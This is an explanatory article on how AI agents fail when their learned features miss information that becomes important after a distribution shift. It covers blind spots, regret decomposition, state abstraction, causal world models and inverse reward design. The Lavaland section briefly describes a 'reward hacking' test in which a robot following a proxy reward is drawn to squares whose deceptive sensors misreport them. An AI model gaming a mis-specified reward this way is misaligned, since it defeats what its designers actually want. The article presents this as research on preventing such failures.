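# How AI agents fail when their features leave out what matters in a new environment

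## Features, salient information and distribution shift

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action. Examples include driving software, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that shops on a website. Each agent bases its choices on a limited set of quantities, called features, that it computes from what it senses, such as the distance to the car ahead or the colour of a traffic light. An agent can perform very well with only a few features if they cover what matters in its environment. Problems arise when the agent moves to a new environment, or its current one changes, and something its features leave out begins to matter.

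*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses a driving agent to show how missing features can cause failures. The agent learns to drive, turn and stop in a simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it confidently keeps driving when an ambulance is close by and it should pull over. Its features don't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so it can't recognise that the situation is unusual. More training in the simulator would not help, because the simulator has no ambulances.

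### The basic terms

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. Agents rarely have access to the state, so they compute features from an *observation*, which consists of their sensor readings. The *feature set* is a map φ from states to lists of numbers, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)). Engineers sometimes choose the features by hand, but more often now a neural network learns them during training, which leaves no written list of features to check.

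A *policy* π is the rule that chooses an action based on φ(s). A *reward function* scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy to get the highest total score it can. The reward often depends on features too. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the standard form in robotics, R(s) = θ·φ(s), where the weights θ set how much each feature counts. For a robot carrying coffee across a table, the features might include the tilt of the cup and the distance to a nearby laptop.

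Now let s₁ be a clear road and s₂ the same road with an ambulance behind the car. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then π(φ(s₁)) = π(φ(s₂)) for any policy π. This is called *state aliasing*, where two different states have the same representation. Aliasing is often harmless, and even useful. For example, a driving agent loses nothing by representing red and blue cars the same way. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the harmful cases *blind spots*. A blind spot is a represented state in which the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that share that representation. Under this definition, an open road is a blind spot for the simulator-trained agent even if an ambulance turns up on only one drive in ten thousand, so a long run of good drives does not prove that the blind spot is absent.

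### What makes information salient

Information is *salient* if it would change which action is best, so what counts as salient depends on the task. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which an agent has to name the left-hand digit. One representation only separates {00, 01} from {10, 11}. It holds one bit of information and allows a perfect score. Another merges 00 with 10 but keeps 01 and 11 as separate states. It holds 1.5 bits on average, but its best possible score is 75%, because half the time the agent has to guess between 00 and 10.

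If the task changes to naming the right-hand digit, the ranking flips. The 1.5-bit representation now allows a perfect score, and the one-bit representation does no better than chance. The toy world is meant only to illustrate established theory, but it shows that a feature set's usefulness for a task depends on which distinctions it preserves rather than how much information it captures.

Salience also depends on the environment. In the simulator, the answer to "is there an ambulance?" is always the same, so it cannot affect the best action, and training does not encourage the agent to develop a feature for it. On city streets, the task is still to drive safely and obey the law, but the best action now depends on whether there is an ambulance. Whether an agent has the right features therefore depends on both its task and its environment.

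### Where a shift can enter

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. The literature has applied the term to several different things, and Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, tidy it up by writing out a single step of interaction. The world is in state s, the agent gets observation o and takes action a, the world moves to state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step is a product:

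p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A shift occurs when at least one of the mechanisms behind these factors changes. For example, a shift occurs if obstacles that moved one cell per step start moving two. As long as they follow the fixed one-cell rule, there is no shift, even though the agent sees something different at every step. There is also no shift when an agent reaches unfamiliar places only because it has learned a new policy.

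The taxonomy sorts shifts by their source, so it doesn't show whether the agent's features are still adequate after a shift. A shift exposes a missing feature if the agent then encounters two states that φ maps to the same features but that call for different actions. The table applies this test to a driving agent.

| Where the shift enters | Factor | Example | Does it expose a missing feature? |
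| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting states | p(s₀) | The drive begins with an ambulance behind the car | Yes, if φ merges this with an empty road |
| Observations | p(o \| s) | The camera now gives a mirror image | No, it spoils features the agent already has |
| The policy's own execution | p(a \| s, o) | The car's computer rounds numbers more coarsely than the training machine did | No, the features may be fine and the action still wrong |
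| Dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | Brakes grip less on wet roads, which the simulator left out | Yes, if no feature registers wetness |
| Reward | p(r \| s, a, s′) | A new law gives buses, but not lorries, right of way | Yes, if φ merges buses and lorries |

The three kinds marked "yes" can also leave the feature set adequate. If the brakes are weaker everywhere, the agent only needs to learn to brake earlier, and its old features are enough for that. A feature is missing when the brakes are weaker only on some roads and the agent cannot tell which. Observation shifts can even take away information the agent once had, as when a fogged lens hides a distinction the sensors used to pick up.

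Wibowo and colleagues treat whatever is fixed when an episode begins as part of the starting state, and appearance that changes during the episode as part of the dynamics. By that convention, the ambulance is a shift in starting states if it is parked in the scene from the start and a shift in dynamics if it comes round the corner later, though the agent needs the same feature in both cases.

Shifts can also be hard to detect from observations. In an example from the same paper, an agent begins 70% of its runs on the left, and its camera reports the side correctly. Then the share of runs that begin on the left drops to 30%, and at the same time the camera starts swapping left and right. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, but that observation is now always wrong. Someone monitoring only the observations would notice nothing wrong until the agent moved.

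Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues re-sorted benchmark results by type of shift. On simulated manipulation tasks, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its performance under large colour changes and about 81% under large changes of camera view.

### Four faults that look alike from outside

Suppose the car fails to pull over for the ambulance. A bystander sees only the failure, but at least four different faults could have caused it, and they need different repairs.

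The information may never have reached the agent, which is a *sensor gap*. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picks up three-dimensional shape but not colour, so a car with only lidar cannot tell a red light from a green one. The car needs another sensor, because better software cannot recover the missing colour. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues build this limit into their model, where a representation can merge what the sensory filter lets through but cannot recover what the filter has lost.

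In a *representation gap*, the sensors capture the information but φ discards it. The ambulance's flashing lights appear in the camera's pixels, but the features record only "vehicle, 20 metres, 50 km/h". Fixing this requires a new feature, and a better camera would not help.

An *unused feature* is one that the agent has but its policy does not use. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found this in robots that take spoken-style instructions. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four robot policies went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Yet a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fit to a network's internal activity, could accurately recover the requested object. The likely reason is that many robot datasets pair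 each scene with one task, so the scene alone predicts what to do. Fixing this calls for retraining on data that pairs the same scene with different instructions.

Last, an *underspecified feature* is one whose importance the training data do not reveal. Merker and colleagues describe a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. Did the distance not matter, or was the person busy with the cup? In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is

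P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations attend to it. When βᵢ is near zero, every value of θᵢ fits the data equally well. Indifference and inattention leave the same trace, so the robot cannot settle the matter by studying the demonstrations harder. It needs more feedback, aimed at that feature. Their robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

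Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, make this easier for the person. They sort features into well-supervised, underspecified and irrelevant ones. The robot then offers pairs of movements that differ in the underspecified features and asks which the person prefers. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions.

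Nobody knows how common each fault is in general, but *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for some models that answer questions about images. If such a model answers "green" about a red traffic light, the wrong answer alone cannot show whether the model failed to encode the red or encoded it and failed to use it. The paper uses a probe to estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

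A probe can pick up a coincidental cue or miss evidence that is there, so the researchers also derived conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant object corrected twice as large a share of the errors where the probe had found evidence as of those where it had not, which supports the diagnosis. I would not apply the exact percentages to other systems, because the two models are small and the questions concerned only colour, material and shape.

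### Recognition regret and decision regret

Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn part of this diagnosis into arithmetic. They split an agent into a recognition step, which computes features from an image, and a decision step, which picks an action from the features. *Regret* is the usual term for the gap between the best attainable score and the agent's own. With V(φ, π) for the long-run reward of feature set φ and policy π, the total regret splits in two:

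recognition regret = (best V over all feature sets and policies) − (best V over all policies, with φ fixed)

decision regret = (best V over all policies, with φ fixed) − V(φ, π)

Recognition regret is the value an agent loses because of its features, even with the best policy those features allow. Decision regret is the additional value it loses when its actual policy is worse than that best policy.

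The worked example has three states, and only state 2 pays a reward. The best agent goes from state 0 to state 1 to state 2, then alternates between 1 and 2. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, this is worth 4.263. If the recognition step returns a random label 10% of the time, even the best policy gets only 3.992, so recognition regret is 0.271. If the policy also acts at random 10% of the time, the value drops to 3.680, so decision regret is 0.312.

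Computing decision regret and recognition regret exactly requires the best possible agent, which nobody has in practice. Hüyük and colleagues instead estimate them after a shift by retraining in the new environment. They first freeze the old features and retrain only the decision step, counting the performance this recovers as decision regret. They then retrain the features too and count any further gain as recognition regret.

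The experiments used small mazes in which an agent fetches a key and unlocks a door. During training, the door's colour indicated its position (red for north, green for centre, blue for south), but in the test every door was grey. On a scale where regret is at most 1, an ordinary agent had a regret of 0.911, of which 0.647 was decision regret. Its features still held the door's position, but its decision step failed when the colour was unfamiliar. For another agent, the researchers hid the true door among false ones of the same colour, so that only colour was informative. Its total regret was similar, at 0.837, but 0.607 of that was recognition regret. A third agent, whose input filter painted every key and door grey, had no regret. The results varied considerably between runs, so which type of regret was larger for each agent is more reliable than the exact amounts.

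Decision errors also occur in language-model agents. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used probes to measure how three open models internally ranked their available moves. In a small grid world, the internal ranking was right but the chosen move was wrong in 34.2% to 58.3% of situations, depending on the model. The ranking was wrong but the move right in at most 1.8%. In a simulated web shop, the first mismatch occurred in 39.8% to 43.9% of situations and the second in 8.3% to 12.7%. New features would do little to fix errors that occur when the internal ranking is already right.

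The split captures three of the four faults. A representation gap produces recognition regret. Unused and underspecified features produce decision regret, provided V measures what people want. A sensor gap produces neither, because the agent is compared with the best agent *with the same observations*, and a blind camera lowers that agent's score too. The result therefore depends on what counts as part of the sensor. When Hüyük and colleagues blanked out random pixels, they counted the blanking as part of the recognition step and found that almost all the regret was recognition regret. Had they counted it as part of the camera, neither regret would have included the loss.

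## Why an agent cannot act well on a difference it does not represent

When φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the agent takes the same action in both states. Its confidence is also the same, as is any novelty score computed from φ to flag unusual inputs. Randomising does not help, because a random policy gives each action a probability π(a | φ(s)), so the agent pulls over equally often in s₁ and s₂.

More training does not help if the features stay fixed. A learning algorithm starts with one function of φ(s), and each update replaces it with another function of φ(s). Two states with the same φ(s) therefore get the same action probabilities, however many updates the algorithm makes.

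Training on real roads exposes the agent to the missing cases, but it still cannot tell them apart. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the agent receives contradictory feedback about situations it represents as the same state, because continuing to drive was acceptable in one and unacceptable in another. It applies whatever it learns from one case to the other. They consider it dangerous to update the policy on such states, and would rather have the agent predict its blind spots and ask for help there.

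### What the missing feature costs

Suppose driving on earns +1 when there is no ambulance and −100 when there is one, while pulling over always earns 0. Let r be the share of drives with an ambulance nearby. The average reward for always driving on is

V(drive on) = (1 − r)·1 + r·(−100) = 1 − 101r

In the simulator r = 0, so always driving on earns the maximum reward, and the agent learns to do that. On real roads with r = 5%, the same policy earns −4.05 on average. An agent that retrains there without an ambulance feature does best by always pulling over, which earns 0. An agent with the feature pulls over only for ambulances and earns 0.95 on average.

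The simulator-trained agent therefore falls 5.00 short of what is possible. Retraining removes 4.05 of that by giving the agent the best policy its features allow, under which the car never goes anywhere. Only a new feature can remove the remaining 0.95. Hüyük and colleagues call the first part decision regret and the second recognition regret.

The blind agent should pull over instead of driving on when r is above 1/101, or about 0.99%, because 1 − 101r is then negative.

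| Ambulance rate | Policy frozen from training | Best policy without the feature | Policy with the feature | Loss retraining removes | Loss only the feature removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | −0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 5% | −4.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 4.05 | 0.95 |
| 20% | −19.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 19.2 | 0.80 |

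Below the switching point, retraining does not change the policy. At a rate of 0.5%, the frozen policy is already the best one available without the feature, even though it never yields to an ambulance. So retraining can leave a policy unchanged even when its features are inadequate. The feature is worth most at the switching point, where driving on and pulling over are equally bad for an agent that cannot see ambulances.

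A feature correlated with ambulances can recover some of the loss, because the agent's best action depends on the chance of an ambulance given the features it has. Suppose the agent can detect large vehicles, which are nearby on 10% of drives, including every drive with an ambulance. If ambulances are nearby on 5% of drives, the agent can pull over for all large vehicles and earn 0.90, almost as much as it would with an ambulance feature. Ramakrishnan and colleagues rely on correlations like this to predict blind spots from features such as a vehicle's size or colour.

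### When merging states is safe

Every useful feature set merges some states, and *state abstraction theory* identifies which merges leave the agent able to act as well as before. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brought the earlier proposals together. An MDP (Markov decision process) is the standard model of an agent that acts in steps, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next.

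The strictest kind of merge they cover is *bisimulation*. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) gives its two conditions. States s₁ and s₂ may share a representation only if, for every action a and every group G of merged states,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

Σ p(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ p(s′ | s₂, a), summing over the states s′ in G

For two states to be grouped together, each action must earn the same reward in both and lead to each group with the same probability. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) has a household example in which an agent can group rooms by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.

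Looser merges only require that certain values or actions match. The *value* of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each type of merge guarantees. The table includes Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from experience.

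| What merged states must share | Does planning with the merged states find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the value estimates may never settle unless the agent gathers its experience with a fixed policy |
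| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Merging states that share the same best action, as in the last row, can still lead an agent to make worse decisions before it reaches them. Suppose that at a junction the left road leads to a reward of 10 and the right road to a reward of 1. Turning left carries a penalty of 2, turning right a penalty of 1, and on both roads the best action is to drive on. If the agent merges the two roads, it gives them a single value, so turning right looks better because the penalty is smaller. The agent ends up with 0 instead of 8. Its features do allow the better policy of turning left and then driving on. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over whole policies may still find such a policy, but an agent that plans from values will miss it.

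Bisimulation can be stricter than necessary. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives a four-state example in which two states lead to different places but have equal values, so merging them loses nothing. The paper also shows that if the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε between merged states, the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to future rewards at each step. For γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε.

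*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that many environments have no two situations that are exactly alike. Approximate results like this are needed for that reason. But the bound is too loose to be useful in the ambulance example, because driving on is worth +1 in one of the merged states and −100 in the other, so ε is at least 101.

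All of these guarantees hold for one reward function and one set of dynamics. If the household agent's job changes from washing dishes to stripping wallpaper, the reward condition fails for rooms it used to merge. A change in dynamics can also make a merge unsafe. Merging wet and dry roads is safe in a simulator that doesn't model wetness, but on real roads the transition condition fails. A bisimulation merge stays safe when the task changes, as long as the new reward is equal across the states in each group. Merges based only on optimal values don't have this guarantee. A merge can also seem safe because the agent's policy keeps it away from the states where the merge would fail, which researchers call policy confounding.

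Walsh and colleagues tried to find features that would carry over to new tasks. Their method solves a sample of tasks and keeps every feature that mattered in at least one of them. In one of their examples, a grid world, each state consists of two position coordinates, a colour and a counter. Merging states while preserving the values of all actions requires keeping the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for one of the actions. That action is never the best one, so a merge that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour along with the counter.

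If the sample is large, their method keeps an optimal policy available in new tasks for every type of merge except the one based only on the best action. They warn that the chosen features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is rare. For example, if a feature matters in 1% of tasks, a random sample of 100 tasks has about a 37% chance of including no task where it matters.

### How far memory can help

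An agent with memory can use past observations as well as current ones. The theory still applies, because an agent can merge histories instead of states, as *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) does with bisimulation. Suppose the agent heard a siren ten seconds ago that has since stopped. The road now looks the same as one with no ambulance, but the histories differ, and the agent can use its memory to tell them apart.

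*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that is in one of several environments and isn't told which. At some point the agent reaches a state that looks the same in two of them but calls for different actions. The paper proves that if the agent is close to optimal in both environments, the contents of its memory at that point must differ between them. The closer the agent is to optimal, the larger this difference must be. Suppose the agent always reaches the state, the wrong action lowers the return by 1, discounting is negligible, and the agent's expected return is 0.1 below the optimum in each environment. Then its two distributions of memory contents must be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

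Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calculates what an agent loses if its memory merges histories that it should separate. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of following one history and a 10% chance of following another, and the agent has to bet on whether it will happen. If the agent's memory is the same for both histories, it wins half the time on average, whatever its betting rule. It could have won 90% of the time by telling the histories apart, so it loses 44% of the attainable success rate.

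Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test. An agent trained in a simulator without ambulances therefore has no reason to remember sirens.

Memory also cannot restore what the features never recorded. If an agent builds its memory from features, then after t steps the memory is

Mₜ = f(φ(o₀), a₀, φ(o₁), a₁, …, φ(oₜ))

Two histories with the same actions and the same features at every step leave the agent with the same memory, even if the real events were different. The agent can infer a hidden variable only if that variable has affected some feature. Sometimes the agent can act to produce such an effect, for example by braking gently to find out how well the road grips.

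Imperfect traces can be of little use when mistakes do great harm. Suppose the agent's features register whether other drivers pull over, which they do before 80% of ambulances arrive and on 2% of drives without an ambulance. At the 5% ambulance rate, the agent still does best to pull over on every drive. If it drove on whenever the other cars kept going, it would earn an average of 0.931 per drive from the safe drives but lose 1.0 to the ambulances it missed. If other drivers pulled over before 90% of ambulances, the agent could earn a net 0.431 per drive, and at 99% it could earn 0.881.

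An agent can also track its uncertainty. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), a planner maintains probabilities for the hidden state and for which environment it is in. The paper proves that, over a fixed number of steps, the value function keeps the form that standard planning algorithms for hidden states rely on. However, the planner can assign probabilities only to possibilities in its model, so someone must already have included ambulances.

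### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate *causal model* of its environment. A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

Each shift is modelled as an *intervention* that changes one or more variables from outside, for example by forcing an ambulance to be present or moving every object two metres to the left. A shift can also be a random mixture of interventions. The agent learns which intervention has occurred and returns a policy. Its regret δ is how much worse that policy performs than the best policy with the same inputs.

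If δ is zero for all such shifts, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the score. If δ is small but not zero, they determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

The proof uses switching points like the one at 1/101. For example, an observer who knows the rewards can work out a city's ambulance rate by watching an agent that cannot see ambulances but responds optimally to any shift. In this city the agent always pulls over. The observer mixes ordinary drives with drives from which an intervention has removed all ambulances, and the agent starts driving on when the share of ordinary drives falls below 19.8%. At that point the ambulance rate across the whole mixture must be 1/101, so the city's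 own rate is 1/(101 × 0.198), or 5%. Richens and Everitt apply this method first to the variables that affect the score directly, then to the causes of those variables, and so on back through the graph.

As the example shows, an agent can meet the theorem's standard without having an ambulance feature. It needs to know how common ambulances are and how they affect the score, but not whether one is behind it now. By pulling over every time, it has zero regret compared with other agents that have the same inputs, though it scores 0.95 less than an agent that can see ambulances. The theorem is about knowledge of how the environment works, which an agent can have without being able to perceive its current situation.

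The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- **The agent is robust to a very large set of shifts.** It must cope with interventions on every environment variable. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would reveal a less complete model.
- **The best policy depends on the environment.** If one action were best everywhere, the agent could be robust without knowing anything.
- **The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its score.** This is true of classifying an image but not of most robotics. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this restriction.
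- **The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions.** In these, a variable can influence the score without ever changing its expected value, so the agent's choices reveal nothing about it.

Critics have also questioned the agent's direct access to the intervention. A LessWrong post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to work out what has changed from their senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the set-up is unnatural, but replied that adapting without being told what has changed is strictly harder, so any agent that manages it must also have learned the causal model. That reply seems right for robust agents, but it gives no reason to expect real agents to be robust.

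The post's other objection is that the theorem describes only behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but this does not show that the agent uses one internally. The reconstructed model also depends on which variables the observer asked about.

The theorem also does not promise that training will produce the required knowledge. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not pin down. Rare events are a particular problem, as a related result makes clear. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many goals in one fully observed environment. They show that an observer can recover the probability P of any transition from such an agent's policy, with an error of at most

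√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence the agent can handle and δ is now its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. For n = 100, δ = 0.1 and an event with a probability of 1%, the bound is about 1.5 percentage points. The error can be larger than the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

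The theorem does not cover shifts that change the set of variables, which is its most important limit for missing features. If a model of the world contains only roads, traffic lights and cars, no intervention on those variables produces an ambulance. A modeller could add a variable for "ambulance present" that was always "no" in the simulator, and the arrival of an ambulance would then count as an intervention. But the theorem would still not cover the agent trained in the simulator, because it applies only to agents that already respond well to that intervention, and this agent does not.

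*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) treats two kinds of change separately. When the environment changes but its variables stay the same, the learner has to estimate how the new environment differs from the old one. When new variables appear, the learner has to identify them, and the paper proves a separate theorem about when that is possible.

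## Reward functions that leave out something people care about

The reward function can lack a feature too. A self-driving car may detect every ambulance and still never pull over, because nothing in its reward depends on ambulances. Better cameras and more training would not help, since the car already earns a high reward.

### What a weighted sum can express

Over a whole trajectory ξ, the sequence of states an agent passes through, the weighted-sum reward common in robotics is

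R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

where φᵢ(ξ) is the total of feature i along the way. Once the designer has fixed the list of features, the k weights are the only choice left. Suppose a delivery robot's features count its steps and the grass squares it crosses. Two routes with 12 steps and 3 grass squares get the same reward whatever the weights are, even if one of them goes through a flower bed. The designer can only discourage trampling flowers by penalising something that happens to go with them.

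A robot's features can also contain the right information in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a robot that records terrain as red, green and blue values. Suppose lava is red (1, 0, 0), grass is green (0, 1, 0) and the target is yellow (1, 1, 0). Yellow is red plus green, so any weighted sum gives the target the reward for lava plus the reward for grass. If lava has a penalty of 10 and grass a penalty of 1, the target gets a penalty of 11. The robot can tell all three apart, but it needs different features for a weighted sum to reward the target while penalizing lava and grass.

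### Treating the reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with certain situations in mind and check that it works there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore propose that the agent treat this *proxy reward* as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for those situations. Their method, inverse reward design, infers which true reward functions could have led the designer to write the proxy.

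Lavaland is a test world in which a robot moves in four directions on a grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The designer, Alice, wants the robot to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so she writes a proxy reward function that balances short paths against staying off grass and doesn't consider lava. The test maps are 5% lava, and a robot that follows her proxy literally has no incentive to avoid it.

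The method starts with a model of how Alice chooses. Let w̃ be the proxy weights, w* the true weights and M̃ the training map. The model assumes that Alice tends to write proxies that produce good behaviour on M̃:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals of a robot that follows the proxy on the training map, and w*ᵀφ̃ is how much Alice truly values that behaviour. The number β sets how reliably she picks a good proxy. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

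P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the *prior*, the agent's belief before it sees the proxy, and the result is the *posterior*. Z(w*) adds up the exponential term over all the proxies Alice could have written. Dividing by it stops the agent from favouring reward functions just because they give higher rewards for everything.

On a map without lava, every trajectory has a lava total of zero, whichever proxy the robot follows. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero, in both Z and the exponential, so it has no effect on the posterior. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the agent's belief about lava doesn't change. Its belief about grass does, because the proxy steers the robot off the grass in training. With a symmetric prior, the agent considers a lava-avoiding reward function as likely as a lava-seeking one, which is the situation the Future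 of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* describes.

Z takes a lot of computation, because each possible proxy requires solving a planning problem. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a sample of proxies. The other infers the reward from β hypothetical demonstrations by Alice with feature totals φ̃, as in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which learns rewards from behaviour.

### Planning for the worst case

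Uncertainty about lava does not protect the robot if it maximises expected reward. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A short route has four steps, one of them through lava, and a detour has six. The robot draws lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 from its posterior. These average zero, so the expected reward is −4 for the short route and −6 for the detour, and the robot goes through the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the trajectory with the best worst case over its sampled weights:

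ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

The short route's worst case is now −14, and the robot takes the detour. In a preliminary comparison, taking the minimum separately at each step worked much better than taking it once for the whole trajectory. The researchers think this is likely because a single sample then only has to contain the worst case for one terrain, rather than for all terrains at once.

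Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the features are encoded so that one action scores zero under every sampled reward function, the agent picks that action unless another beats it under all of them. Shifting the encoding could change the choice, even though the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers compared several reference points, and the average feature totals from training worked best. They suspect this is because the test maps still allowed routes much like those in training.

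### The four Lavaland tests

In two of the tests, the agent's features separated lava from everything else. In the other two, the designer had built no lava indicator, and each square instead produced 50 noisy numbers whose average pattern depended on the square's terrain.

| Test | What the reward uses | How the researchers set the proxy | Result with inverse reward design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
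| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Random weights | The robot avoids lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training, but on lava one reports grass and the other target | Random weights | The robot visits the deceptive squares less often |
| Raw observations | The 50 numbers | Linear fit to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target | Much the same benefit as with indicators |
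| Classifier | A classifier's label of dirt, grass or target | Weights of +0.1, −0.2 and +1 on the labels | The robot enters lava more often, as does the literal one |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. They plot these shares without giving the numbers, so the comparison between conditions is clearer than the size of each effect.

In the reward-hacking test, the proxy could have put its weight on either sensor and produced the same behaviour in training. The agent treats both weightings as possible and heads for a target on which the sensors agree. The same ambiguity arises with a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts success in training only because it coincides there with what matters.

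The classifier made the task harder because it had to give lava one of three labels, all of them wrong. If a map had five lava squares and the classifier labelled each at random, there would be an 87% chance that it labelled at least one as a target. A robot that followed the proxy reward literally would then have a reason to go there. Inverse reward design also struggled, because it fitted a linear reward on the raw numbers to behaviour that was based on labels, and the labels are not a linear function of those numbers.

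The raw-observations result is the most relevant to missing features, since the robot avoided lava even though Alice forgot about it. It could do so because its sensors distinguished lava from other terrain. Suppose a robot measures brightness and heat, with readings of (1, 0) for dirt, (2, 0) for grass and (2, 5) for lava. Nothing in training is hot, so the weight on heat can't be inferred from the proxy, and the agent's sampled reward functions give lava different rewards. Without the heat sensor, lava reads 2, the same as grass. Every sampled reward function then gives them the same reward, so the agent has no reason to be more cautious about lava than about grass. Inverse reward design can therefore make up for a feature the designer forgot to build only if there is no state aliasing in the observations that hides the difference.

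Caution can lose points even when it works as intended. In the route example, the detour loses 2 points if the unfamiliar square is harmless and 12 if it holds a reward of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions.

The prior is a more basic difficulty, because training without lava leaves the belief about lava unchanged and the robot's caution comes entirely from the prior. With a prior that only allowed lava weights between −1 and +1, the robot would cross the lava in the route example, because the worst case would be −5 and the detour lowers the reward by 6. One reviewer for NIPS (2017), where the paper was published, asked how to choose the prior, and another wanted a realistic task with a reward written by a person. The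 published tests use computer-generated proxies. They also model Alice's mistakes as independent, whereas a real designer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

### Asking the designer more questions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single proxy with a series of questions. In its example, Alice writes a reward function for an agent that buys flights. She likes low prices but would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid an overnight flight. At first she rewards only a low price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. On its next purchase, the agent buys an overnight flight she dislikes.

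Plain inverse reward design cannot learn Alice's view of overnight flights from the final proxy, because the $7 flight was best whatever she thought of them. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that would both pick a worse flight, one a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, which suggests that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her. The method selects each question to maximize the expected information about the true reward.

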